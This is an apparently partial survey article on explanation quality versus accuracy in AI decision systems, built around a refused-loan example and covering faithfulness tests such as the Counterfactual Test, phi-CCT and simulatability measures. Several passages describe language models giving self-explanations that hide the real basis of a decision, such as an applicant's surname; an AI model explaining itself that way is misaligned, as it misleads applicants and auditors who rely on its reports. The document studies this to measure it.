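# Whether explanation quality and predictive accuracy trade off in AI decision systems

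## What would it mean for explanation quality and accuracy to trade off?

An AI decision system takes the facts of a case and returns a decision or recommendation, such as whether to lend money, treat a patient or detain someone. Many of these systems learn from past cases. Their users want correct decisions on new cases, which is predictive accuracy, and also want to know why the system made a given decision. Many people believe that the more accurate a system is, the harder its decisions are to explain. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, describe an ongoing debate between people who believe this and people who think the conflict is rare in practice.

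The belief that explanation quality and accuracy trade off has consequences whether or not it is true. A bank that accepts it will buy an opaque system wherever mistakes are expensive. Rudin (2018) complains in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that because of this belief, many researchers don't even try to build a readable model.

### One refused loan, explained four ways

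An applicant asks a bank for 8,000 dollars. She earns 30,000 a year, owes 15,000, and missed two payments in the past twelve months. The bank's system refuses her. The explanation the bank can give her depends on how it built the system.

Suppose the lender uses an interpretable model, one whose whole decision rule a person can read. The rule might be to refuse anyone who missed two or more payments in the past year and owes more than 40 per cent of annual income, and to lend to everyone else. The rule also serves as the explanation, because the applicant can see that both conditions apply to her and that she would have got the loan if she had owed 12,000 or less.

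If the bank instead uses a black-box model, such as one that combines the outputs of several hundred decision trees, nobody can read the rule. After the decision, the bank runs a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation, often a list of features with weights. The list might show that the missed payments counted most against her, then the debts, while six years in the same job counted slightly in her favour. Two widely used methods for making such lists are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs for cases close to hers. SHAP uses a formula from cooperative game theory to divide the output among the features. With either method, the explanation is produced separately from the decision and can misrepresent how the model reached it.

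A large language model could also read her file, recommend refusal and write a paragraph of reasons, known as a self-explanation. The factors it mentions may not have determined the recommendation, even if the paragraph reads like a letter from a careful loan officer.

The last possibility is a formal proof. The bank has written lending rules, and someone translates them into logic. The relevant rule is to refuse if *m* ≥ 2 and *d* > 0.4*y*, where *m* is missed payments, *d* is debts and *y* is income. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, receives this rule, the applicant's figures and the statement "do not refuse". It finds that they cannot all be true, so the refusal follows from the rules. The idea is old. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects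 Agency (DARPA), describes early AI systems that reasoned over symbols and could print a trace of their inference steps as the basis for an explanation. According to the call, those systems cost too much to build and broke down on real-world complexity.

### Four things "a good explanation" can mean

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the decision. An explanation can match a system's outputs without being faithful, as an example from Rudin shows. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race in the data, a second model that "explains" the predictions by race could reproduce them fairly well while being false about how the first model works. In the loan example, a feature list might include the applicant's postcode as a reason even though the black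 box never used it.

That race-based explanation does have some simulatability, which is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the system's decisions on other inputs. Someone using the false rule would often predict those decisions correctly.

Rudin goes further and argues that every explanation of a black box must be partly wrong, because a perfectly faithful one would be identical to the model. This seems right for an explanation meant to represent the whole model, but it is less convincing for an explanation of one refusal, which can leave out most of the model and still be true of that refusal.

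Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation seems sensible to people, whether or not it is faithful to the model. Garouani and colleagues imagine a model that puts a person with a good credit history in the high-risk group and gives the high credit score as the reason. A loan officer would find this absurd. But if the model did learn a perverse pattern from its training data, the explanation is faithful, and its absurdity alerts the bank to the fault. An explanation can also be plausible without being simulatable. Rudin shows heat maps of where an image classifier "looks" in a photograph of a dog. The map for the label "Siberian husky" seems sensible, but the map for "transverse flute" is nearly the same, so a viewer could not tell from either map which label the classifier would choose.

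Legibility, or checkability, is how well a reader with limited time or skill can tell from the stated reasoning whether the answer is right. It doesn't depend on whether that reasoning produced the answer. Suppose the language model refused the applicant because of her surname, but wrote two lines citing the lending rules, her debts and her missed payments. She can check those lines in a minute, and the refusal is correct under the rules. The explanation is legible but unfaithful. A proof that runs for thousands of steps through a full rulebook is faithful but not legible, because it records exactly how the refusal follows but she couldn't check it unaided. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, report a similar problem with the early symbolic systems, whose users needed more than a summary of the inner workings.

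Gunning and Aha's own scheme for evaluating explanations also uses several separate measures. Users rate an explanation for clarity and usefulness, predict what the system will do, and perform a task with its help. The ratings come close to measuring plausibility, the predictions measure simulatability, and task performance reflects part of the purpose of legibility. Faithfulness is not measured separately and enters only through how accurately users understand the system.

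### A trade-off as a frontier

Once a quality is chosen, "trade-off" can be defined exactly. Give each available system *s* an accuracy *a*(*s*) and a score *q*(*s*) for that quality. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates form the frontier. There is a trade-off if the frontier contains at least two systems with different scores, because switching from one to the other raises one score and lowers the other.

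Some invented numbers for the bank:

| System | Loans decided correctly | Other decisions that readers of the explanation predict |
|---|---|---|
| Readable rule | 78% | 95% |
| Voting trees with a feature list | 82% | 70% |
| Language model with its own reasons | 77% | 60% |

The readable rule dominates the language model, which is therefore off the frontier. The rule and the trees do trade off, since the trees are four points more accurate but 25 points less simulatable. Suppose an analyst then fits an additive model, which adds up a separate score for each feature, and it reaches 82 per cent accuracy and 95 per cent simulatability. This model dominates everything in the table, so the trade-off disappears.

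Whether there is a trade-off therefore depends on which systems exist at the time and which quality of explanation is measured. The same three systems might rank differently on legibility. Losing a tenth of a point of accuracy to get a readable rule also meets the definition of a trade-off, but few lenders would care about a loss that small. The fact that accurate models tend to be hard to read isn't enough to establish a trade-off, because a readable model may be less accurate only because it was badly built.

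### Three claims under one name

People who say that accuracy and explanation conflict may have any of three claims in mind, and they need different evidence.

**Restriction in principle.** Let *F* be all the models the bank could use, *G* the ones a person can read, and *R*(*f*) the share of new cases that model *f* gets wrong. Then

$$\min_{g \in G} R(g) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in F} R(f),$$

because every model in *G* is also in *F*. Restricting the choice can never raise the best attainable accuracy. This is a matter of logic and no experiment could refute it, but it settles very little, since the two sides may be equal. To prove a real gap, one would have to exhibit a pattern that no readable model can express, such as an outcome that depends on whether an odd number of thirty yes-or-no facts hold, which defeats any short decision tree. To prove there is none, one would need a readable model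 whose error is already down at the level that chance in the outcomes makes unavoidable.

The inequality also applies only where requiring an explanation limits which models the bank can choose. If the bank instead adds a post-hoc list of features, it doesn't change the model and so cannot lower its accuracy, but the list may not accurately reflect how the model made its decision.

**Restriction on finite data.** The bank never gets the best model in either set. It gets whatever its algorithm finds in, say, 5,000 past loans. Write *ĝ* for the readable model it actually learns and *R*\* for the lowest error in *F*. Then

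$$R(\hat g) - R^* = \underbrace{R(\hat g) - \min_{g \in G} R(g)}_{\text{cost of learning}} + \underbrace{\min_{g \in G} R(g) - R^*}_{\text{cost of restriction}}.$$

Shrinking *G* can only increase the error from restricting the choice of models or leave it unchanged. But it often reduces the error from learning, because a smaller set has fewer models that fit chance patterns in the sample. Researchers have to measure which effect is larger. The claim gains support if readable models do worse on held-out cases, across many datasets, by more than the variation between runs, and it fails if they do as well or better. The comparison must also be fair, which is hard to achieve. Rudin questions whether anyone should judge readable models by comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She also objects to fixing the dataset beforehand, since analysts who can read a model may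 find errors in the data and correct them.

**Wear from training.** This claim is about what happens to a single model as its training goal changes. If the bank trains its language model further and rewards explanations that applicants accept, the model may get better at persuasive letters and worse at picking out who will repay. If the bank rewards only correct forecasts, the written reasons may drift into something nobody can follow. A simple form of the combined goal is

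$$J = J_{\text{accuracy}} + \lambda\, J_{\text{explanation}},$$

where λ sets the weight on explanation. The natural test trains copies of one model at several values of λ, including zero, and measures accuracy and each of the four qualities before and after. The copy at zero matters because further training can do damage by itself. If accuracy falls steadily as λ rises, or some quality falls as λ shrinks, the claim has support; if both hold steady or improve together, it does not.

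The two empirical claims are independent. Readable models might match black boxes on loan records while training degrades language models' reasoning, or the reverse could be true. The inequality is certain, but it supports neither claim.

### Where the belief came from

The statistician Leo Breiman made a famous early statement of the belief in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which divided his profession into two cultures. Data modellers assume that a particular random process generated the data and fit that process. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and judge a model by its predictions on new cases. Breiman wanted more of the algorithmic culture but thought it meant giving up interpretability, a problem he called the Occam dilemma: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a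 B for prediction. He gave random forests, in which many trees vote, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

He supported the grades with measurements, though the gains varied by dataset. Using a forest instead of a single tree cut test error from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent on a dataset of letters and from 5.9 to 2.9 per cent on breast cancer data, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent on diabetes data.

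Breiman, however, thought that whether to choose accuracy or interpretability was the wrong question, because the goal was reliable information about how inputs relate to outcomes, and an accurate black box could supply it. His example used data on 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables. Predicting that everyone survives had an error rate of 20.6 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent for logistic regression, a standard readable method, and 12.3 per cent for a random forest. He then scrambled the forest's variables one at a time to see how much the error rose, an early form of post-hoc explanation, and found two that mattered. Logistic regression on one of those two alone had an error rate of 15.7 per cent, lower than with all 19. The dataset is tiny, but in this case the black box helped find a readable model that was both simpler and more accurate.

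In a comment printed with the essay, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring firm Fair, Isaac described a scorecard that added up 162 weights and slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connections on the same data. Hoadley did not claim that this would happen on every dataset, and his firm sold scorecards. Breiman replied that the firm's algorithm was an exception. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that it is the norm, and that Breiman's idea of a simple model was limited to linear models and trees that his software had not fully optimised.

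In a call for proposals dated 10 August 2016, DARPA asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, adding that the best-performing methods are "often" the least explainable. The next day Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed prospective bidders a chart of this trade-off, with prediction accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. About a dozen techniques were spread between deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. Rudin points out that no data generated the chart and that its axes have no units. It is also unclear what experiment could have produced it, and anyone can create such a slope by removing parts of a complex model until it performs worse.

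DARPA had not claimed that the graph plotted real data. Gunning's slide labels it "notional", and when Gunning and Aha reprinted it in 2019, they called it notional again and wrote that there "seems to be" a tension between performance and explainability. DARPA was also asking for new techniques that would be more explainable and still perform well. In the terms used above, it described the frontier as it thought it stood in 2016 and offered money to move it. Because the chart contains no data, it isn't evidence for or against a trade-off, but Breiman's error rates are still evidence for one.

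Those who expect a trade-off can point to such error rates, and to the fact that a flexible model can use patterns that a short rule cannot express. Their opponents reply that a dataset often admits many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a search can find some that a person can read. Rudin limits that reply to problems where the outcome is partly a matter of chance, such as loan repayment, and grants that enormously complex networks dominate in vision and language.

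## How is the quality of an explanation measured?

Researchers can measure accuracy by counting correct predictions on held-out cases, but explanations have no answer key. When a bank's neural network refuses a loan, nobody knows for certain which facts made the difference, so researchers can't simply mark its stated reasons right or wrong. Instead, they change something, usually the input or the written reasoning, and observe the effect. Different changes test different qualities, and two reasonable tests can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

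### Deletion, imitation and ratings

An explanation that points at parts of the input, such as a feature list or a set of highlighted words, allows a simple check. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that the model gives to its original answer on input *x*, and *r* for the parts that the explanation names. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

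Comprehensiveness is how much the model's probability for its decision falls when a tester deletes the parts of the input that the explanation names, and it should be large. Sufficiency is how much the probability falls when the tester deletes everything else, and it should be close to zero. Suppose the bank's black box gives a probability of 0.9 for refusing the applicant, and the feature list names her missed payments and her debts. If the probability drops to 0.3 without those two entries and to 0.85 with only them, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05, both good scores.

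Deletion can mislead, though. A loan file full of blanks may resemble nothing in the training data, so the probability may fall because the file is strange rather than because the deleted entries mattered. Some researchers retrain the model on the reduced data to avoid this, but they are then testing a different model from the one that refused the loan. Deletion can also understate a feature's importance when features overlap. If the file records both total debts and monthly repayments, deleting either one may change little even though the model relies on both. The method also works only when the explanation is made of pieces of the input. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, point out that free-text explanations often use words the input doesn't contain, which leaves nothing to delete.

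When the explanation is a simple surrogate model *g* that imitates a black box *f*, the usual score is agreement, the share of cases on which *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*). If a bank's black box approves 90 per cent of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 90 per cent of the time but explains none of its refusals. Even near-perfect agreement wouldn't show that the two models use the same facts. Rudin gives the example of a surrogate that uses race to imitate a model that never used it.

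Researchers can also ask people to rate explanations. These ratings measure how plausible an explanation seems, and people may like one that has little to do with the model. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) warn against relying on ratings for this reason. They cite earlier work in which people sometimes preferred methods that gave little information about a model's predictions. As another example, Atanasova and colleagues note that some widely used heat maps can be independent of the model's parameters.

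### Describing a decision and driving it

Under Jacovi and Goldberg's widely used definition, an explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. The definition leaves open whether the explanation must also help produce the answer. Siegel and colleagues therefore distinguish explanatory faithfulness, which requires that the explanation reflect how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, which also requires that the answer depend on the written reasoning.

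An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot be causally faithful, because it could not have affected the answer, though it may still be true. Writing the reasons first, as in a chain of thought, makes causal faithfulness possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the answer may already be determined and not depend on the written reasons.

The written reasons may also be incomplete even when the recommendation depends on them. Suppose the bank's language model writes its reasons before its recommendation, and an applicant's surname leads it to write that her finances look precarious, without mentioning the surname. If a tester changes "precarious" to "sound", the model recommends the loan. The change shows that the recommendation depends on the written reasons, but it doesn't reveal the surname's influence on them.

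Researchers test whether a model's answer causally depends on its reasoning by editing the reasoning and keeping the question the same. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) let a model answer a question normally, then run it again with a subtly flawed argument for a particular wrong answer inserted at the start of its reasoning. Another language model then reads the reasoning, any separate explanation and the final answer, and records which answer each part supports. Han and colleagues call this the part's stance.

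Their definition has two conditions. An output is stance-consistent (χ = 1) if all its parts support the same answer, or if a later part that departs from an earlier one identifies what was wrong with it. The reasoning has causal influence (κ = 1) if the planted argument changes the stance of the model's new reasoning or of its new answer. For a normal output *o* and an output *o′* produced after the planting,

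$$RF(o,o') = \chi(o)\cdot\chi(o')\cdot\kappa(o,o').$$

The model counts as faithful on that question only if all three factors equal 1. Han and colleagues exclude questions where the planted argument supports the model's original stance, because an unchanged answer would then be ambiguous.

Under this definition, a model counts as unfaithful (κ = 0) if it spots the planted mistake, points it out, and returns to its original stance in both reasoning and answer. Many readers would call that good reasoning. Han and colleagues describe their measure as a behavioural proxy and don't claim that it captures the model's internal process.

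*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a shorter procedure with three prompts. The first has a model answer the question using only the explanation. The second is a request for the fewest edits to the explanation that would support a different answer, and the third repeats the question with the edited explanation. If the answer changes to match the edits, the explanation can determine an answer. This doesn't show that the explanation determined the original answer, because the prompts leave out the original input.

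Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring explanatory faithfulness separately from causal dependence. First, a capable model may solve many tasks without writing anything down, in which case its answer won't depend on its written reasoning, even if that reasoning is accurate. Second, a model might come to use words with its own meanings, so its answer would depend on the text but the text would mislead a human reader.

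### The Counterfactual Test

Atanasova and colleagues wanted to test whether free-text explanations are faithful. They couldn't know which of the original words had influenced the model's output, so their Counterfactual Test adds new words whose effect they could observe.

1. The model reads an input *x* and gives an answer *f*(*x*).
2. An editing program inserts *W*, one or more adjacent words, to make a new input *x′*.
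3. The model reads *x′* and gives a new answer *f*(*x′*) with a new explanation *e′*. The test goes on only if the answer has changed.
4. If *e′* mentions none of the inserted words, it is unfaithful.

In symbols, the explanation fails when

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad W \cap e' = \varnothing.$$

One of their examples comes from a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony. The second is "A tall person in a suit", and the model correctly answers that neither relation holds. When the editor changes the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switches to contradiction, which is also sensible. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed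 the answer.

The editor is a small language model trained to fill gaps of up to three tokens so that the text fits a given answer. For each input, it tries four candidate insertions at each of four positions. As a baseline, Atanasova and colleagues also inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. They matched words automatically, then manually checked 800 explanations for paraphrases of the insertions and found none.

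This test gives two rates of omission, one among changed answers and one among all cases. In one run on commonsense questions, the editor changed the answer in 53.83 per cent of test cases, and the new explanation omitted the inserted words in 86.17 per cent of those. Multiplying the two gives 46.38 per cent of all cases, the kind of figure Atanasova and colleagues use as their main result. That figure depends partly on how many insertions the editor tries, since trying more will find more that change the answer. Later papers mostly use the rate among changed answers.

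Failing this test is good evidence that an explanation left something out, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the explanation is complete. The editor may not have found the word that would have exposed an omission, and the test covers only the reason for the changed answer. A failure is not conclusive either, because the inserted word might have shifted the model's attention to another part of the sentence, which then decided the answer. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare and argue that the explanation should mention the inserted word anyway, because inserting it changed the answer.

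### Words that made no difference

Siegel and colleagues found that a model can get a perfect score on the Counterfactual Test by repeating its whole input as the explanation, because it then never omits an inserted word. They concluded that a useful explanation has to mention what mattered and leave out what didn't.

They objected as well to treating a change of answer as all or nothing. An insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49 to 51 per cent may flip the answer and count as important, while one that moves it from 1 to 49 per cent counts for nothing. Their remedy measures the impact of an insertion by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after it,

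$$TVD(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\lvert P(y)-Q(y)\rvert,$$

where *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities and the sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if nothing moved and 1 if all the probability went from some answers to others.

In one of their cases, the model must judge whether a description of three people riding a carriage pulled by four horses entails or contradicts the statement that the horses are scrawny, or does neither. It first assigns 0.1 per cent probability to entailment, 75.0 per cent to neither and 23.6 per cent to contradiction. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" lowers the probability of neither to 4.9 per cent and raises that of contradiction to 94.4 per cent, while entailment stays at 0.1 per cent. The distance between the two predictions is half the sum of these changes, (0.701 + 0.708) / 2, or about 0.70. The model's explanation is "The horses are joyous,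 so they are not scrawny." The logic is poor, but the explanation mentions a word that had a large effect on the prediction.

The Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Because a mention is a yes-or-no matter, the correlation takes the form

$$CCT = \frac{\overline{T}_{M}-\overline{T}_{\neg M}}{s_T}\sqrt{\frac{n_M\,n_{\neg M}}{n^2}}.$$

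Here $\overline{T}_{M}$ is the average distance for the insertions that the explanations mention, and $\overline{T}_{\neg M}$ is the average for those they omit. $s_T$ is the standard deviation of all the distances, and the *n*s are the numbers of mentioned, omitted and total insertions. The score lies between −1 and 1. It is highest when explanations mention exactly the words whose impact exceeds some threshold, and it is zero when there is no linear correlation between whether a word is mentioned and its impact.

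### A worked example

Computing the CCT requires the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to proprietary models don't always provide. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version called the phi-CCT that needs only the text of the answers. It replaces the distance with a yes-or-no variable for whether the top answer changed, and correlates that with the yes-or-no variable for a mention. The name comes from the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

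Suppose a tester makes 100 insertions and counts what happens.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Answer stays the same | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The Counterfactual Test uses only the top row. Five of the 20 explanations omit the word that changed the answer, so 25 per cent are unfaithful. (If each insertion went into a different test case, the headline rate over all cases would be 5 per cent.) The phi coefficient uses all four cells:

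$$\phi = \frac{15\cdot 60 - 5\cdot 20}{\sqrt{20\cdot 80\cdot 35\cdot 65}} = \frac{800}{1908} \approx 0.42.$$

These explanations give a reader some information about which words affect the answer. Words mentioned in the explanation changed the answer in 15 of 35 cases (43 per cent), compared with 5 of 65 (8 per cent) for words it omitted.

If the model mentions every inserted word, the top row of the table becomes 20 and 0, the bottom row becomes 80 and 0, and the Counterfactual Test gives a perfect score of 0 per cent unfaithful. Mentioned words changed the answer 20 times in 100, the same rate as for all insertions, so a mention gives the reader no information about whether that word changed the answer. Phi is undefined because one column of the table is empty, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. If the explanations instead left out a few inserted words at random, phi would be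 defined, with an expected value of zero.

Siegel and colleagues call a metric α-gameable if some model can score α on it even though the words its explanations mention are statistically independent of the words that changed its answers. They state theorems that the Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable when scored by the share of decisive words mentioned, and that neither the CCT nor the phi-CCT is more than 0-gameable. A model therefore can't do well on these two correlational metrics without some information about which words mattered.

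The problem arises even with models that nobody trained to exploit it. In the 2024 experiments, when the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered before explaining, its explanations omitted the decisive word in 24.1 per cent of cases on ECQA, a set of five-option commonsense questions, and in 29.3 per cent on e-SNLI, the sentence-pair task. By that measure its ECQA explanations were more faithful. The e-SNLI explanations were more faithful by the CCT, however, scoring 0.411 against 0.083 for ECQA. The ECQA explanations were long and tended to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words had any effect.

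### How long should an explanation be?

The correlational scores depend on how often insertions change the answer, so they can fall even when the explanations are no worse. In the worked example, the explanations mention 75 per cent of the words that mattered and 25 per cent of those that didn't. If those two rates stayed the same but only 20 insertions in 1,000 changed the answer, phi would fall from 0.42 to 0.16.

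Phi is strongly biased toward short explanations when changes are this rare. The table compares two invented explanation styles, each tested on 1,000 insertions, 20 of which change the answer.

| | Full explanations | Terse explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive words mentioned | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Other words mentioned | 245 of 980 | 10 of 980 |
| Unfaithful by the Counterfactual Test | 25% | 50% |
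| Phi | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The full explanations score higher on the Counterfactual Test, while the terse ones score higher on phi. Real tests produce proportions like these. Siegel and colleagues inserted words into ComVE, a task in which the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense. Only 1.4 per cent of the insertions changed the answer of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. That model scored higher on both correlational measures when its prompt asked for concise explanations.

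Their solution treats each explanation as a classifier that sorts words into those that mattered and those that didn't. The share of decisive words it mentions is its true positive rate (TPR), and the share of other words it mentions is its false positive rate (FPR). They prompt the model five times with different instructions about length, plot the five pairs of rates, and measure the area under the outer boundary of the points. The result, called F-AUROC, runs from 0.5 for explanations with no information to 1 for perfect ones. If a model produces only one pair of rates, the area is

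$$\frac{1 + TPR - FPR}{2},$$

which is 0.75 for the full explanations above and 0.74 for the terse ones. A model that could write in either style on request would get 0.81. The frequency of changed answers no longer affects the result.

F-AUROC summarizes how well a model can explain its decisions across several explanation lengths, but an applicant gets a single letter. An auditor checking whether the bank uses surnames would accept many irrelevant words to avoid missing the decisive one, while the applicant may want only the few facts that mattered. Neither can tell from a combined score whether the explanations suit their purpose, so it is worth publishing the two rates alongside it.

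### Can a reader predict the next decision?

Counting the words mentioned in an explanation shows whether information is present, but not whether a person can use it. Tests of counterfactual simulatability measure use directly. An observer sees a question and the model's answer and explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a related question.

Let *C* be the follow-up questions on which the explanation allows the observer to commit to a prediction, *h*(*x′*) the prediction and *f*(*x′*) the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of those predictions that are right:

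$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x'\in C}\mathbf{1}[h(x')=f(x')].$$

Generality is the diversity of the questions in *C*, usually measured as one minus the average similarity between pairs of them. The explanation "I refuse anyone who owes 15,000 on an income of 30,000 and has missed two payments" allows perfect predictions, but about very few applicants. "I refuse anyone in debt" allows predictions about most applicants, but they would often be wrong. The bank's rule about missed payments and debts allows accurate predictions about a wide range of applicants.

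High precision doesn't prove that the explanation helped. The observer might have guessed the next answer from general knowledge, particularly if the model is usually right. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, therefore run the test twice, first without the explanation and then with it, and report the gain

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}.$$

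A negative gain means the explanation misled the observer. Hong and Roth used both people and language models as observers. The people predicted a "robot's" answers to yes-or-no questions, and the instructions told them to say what the robot would answer, not what they believed themselves.

The gain depends heavily on the observer. Explanations written after the answer raised a weaker language model's accuracy by 0.315 on average and a stronger one's by only 0.156. The stronger observer already predicted well without explanations, so it had less room to improve. The choice of follow-up questions also mattered. The weaker observer had some of its largest gains on questions that swapped a key term for a near-synonym, and the stronger one on questions that changed a quantifier, such as "all" to "some". Gains are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different observers or questions.

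The explanation may also teach the observer about the task rather than the model. Hong and Roth (2026) tested for this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using questions about short passages. They gave the observer one model's chain of thought and had the observer predict another model's answers. A Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 percentage points and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the gain seems to have come from facts about the passage that helped to predict any competent model's answers. The reasoning is still useful to a reader, but the gain is poor evidence that it describes how Llama in particular reached its answer.

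### Explanations that name a different case

A language model can also explain a decision by naming a change that would have reversed it, such as "I would have approved the loan if you had owed 12,000." This statement is valid if the model approves the changed application when it sees it in a fresh session. It is minimal if no smaller change would have been enough. For a distance *d* between inputs and a desired answer *y*\*, a proposed input *x′* has both properties when

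$$f(x') = y^* \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,x') = \min_{z:\,f(z)=y^*} d(x,z).$$

If the model follows the readable rule from the loan example, the applicant's debts would have to fall from 15,000 to 12,000 for the bank to approve her. "If you had owed nothing" is valid but far from minimal, and acting on it would make her repay 12,000 more than necessary. "If you had owed 14,000" is a smaller change but invalid, because the bank would still refuse her. If only her debts change, 12,000 is the only figure that is both valid and minimal.

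To check validity, the tester only has to run the model again. Checking minimality requires a measure of distance, so somebody has to decide whether one fewer missed payment is a larger or smaller change than 3,000 less debt. With a small table, the tester can run the model on every combination of values and find the nearest one that is approved. Free text has no obvious measure of distance and far too many possible edits to try. But a tester who checks only validity will give a perfect score to explanations that propose very large changes, much as the Counterfactual Test gives a perfect score to an explanation that repeats the whole input.

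### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

Critics have questioned the insertions because random adjectives can produce unnatural sentences. One example, "A takeout person is in front of a brick wall", reduced Llama 2's probability of entailment from 93.4 to 0.8 per cent. The drop may simply be a reaction to the odd wording, in which case the test is a poor guide to explanations in normal use. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues had a language model judge which insertions made sense and kept the best 20 per cent. In 2025 they found that many insertions that passed this cutoff were still highly unnatural, so they kept only the best 5 per cent. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses insertions written by GPT, 20 for each input, to keep the text coherent.

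The score depends on which words are inserted. In one of Atanasova and colleagues' setups on the sentence-pair task, inserting random words changed 38.85 per cent of answers, and explanations omitted the inserted word in 60.39 per cent of those cases. Words chosen by the trained editor changed 56.70 per cent of answers, and explanations omitted them in 46.12 per cent of those cases. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the random words were rarer in the dataset. If so, some of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from the model's tendency to avoid unusual words.

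Automatic word matching causes other errors. It misses synonyms, and it counts "it is irrelevant that the suit is blue" as a mention of "blue" even when that word decided the answer. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions instead, but early results suggested that this would introduce new errors. Inserting one word at a time also hides redundant reasons. If an applicant's missed payments already guarantee a refusal, adding a bankruptcy to her file won't change the answer, though the model may give both facts equal weight.

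The tests also rank models differently. Atanasova and colleagues devised a second one, the input reconstruction test, which builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. It is close to a sufficiency test for free text. They trained models in four ways on ComVE and applied both tests. A model trained to answer and explain jointly, with each explanation written for the answer it had chosen, failed the Counterfactual Test least often, on 42.9 per cent of cases, but failed the reconstruction test most often, on 40.3 per cent. A setup with separate models for explaining and answering, which wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one, failed the Counterfactual Test most often, on 51.9 per cent of cases, but failed only 28.5 per cent of reconstructions. These results don't contradict each other, because an explanation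 can mention a decisive word without giving sufficient reasons, but the best model on one test was not the best on the other.

Metrics that share a design agree more closely. Across the many settings Siegel and colleagues tried in 2025, the phi-CCT accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the CCT, while the original Counterfactual Test accounted for 9 per cent. The 92 per cent figure is a good reason to use the phi-CCT when probabilities are unavailable, but it can't show that either score is right, because both use the same insertions and word matching.

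These disagreements stem from the lack of a known correct explanation to compare against. Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), argue that many supposed tests of faithfulness measure only self-consistency, because they compare a model's outputs with each other and never examine its internal workings. Siegel and colleagues reply that inserting a word into the input does reveal something about those workings. If the added word changes the model's probabilities, its decision depends on that word in that context, and it is fair to check whether the explanation reflects that dependence. They add that examining a model's internals doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Later work found that one method, which used internal activations to find out what a model "knows", often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

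The reply seems right about the one word that the tester inserted. The tester knows that this word mattered, though not how the model used it, and so can partly check the part of the explanation about it. That knowledge doesn't help the tester check the rest of the explanation, or an explanation of the original decision, which the model made before the tester inserted the word.

Siegel and colleagues raise another problem, which better insertions won't solve. Their tasks need only common sense, and a good model may solve them much as a person would. If it has learned to write explanations that people find sensible, those explanations will often match its real reasons by coincidence, and it will score well without reporting how it reached its answers. The explanations would stop matching in the cases that matter most to an auditor, such as a refusal that depended on a surname. Siegel and colleagues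 suggest testing models on tasks where full accuracy requires using a feature that the instructions say to ignore, so that the model has an incentive to hide how it decided.

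## Do interpretable models predict less accurately on tabular data?

An interpretable model avoids most of these testing problems, because its rule is also its explanation. A bank needs to know how much accuracy it would lose by using one. Much of the evidence comes from tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a named fact such as income or age. Loan files and many hospital and court records take this form.

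Whether interpretable models predict less accurately on tabular data depends heavily on the type of model. Single decision trees and logistic regression, which Breiman tested, are still less accurate than black-box models on many datasets. Additive models that fit a flexible curve to each variable come closer to black-box accuracy and sometimes exceed it.

### One curve for each feature

A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve. To score a case, it reads one number off each curve and adds the numbers up:

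$$g(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

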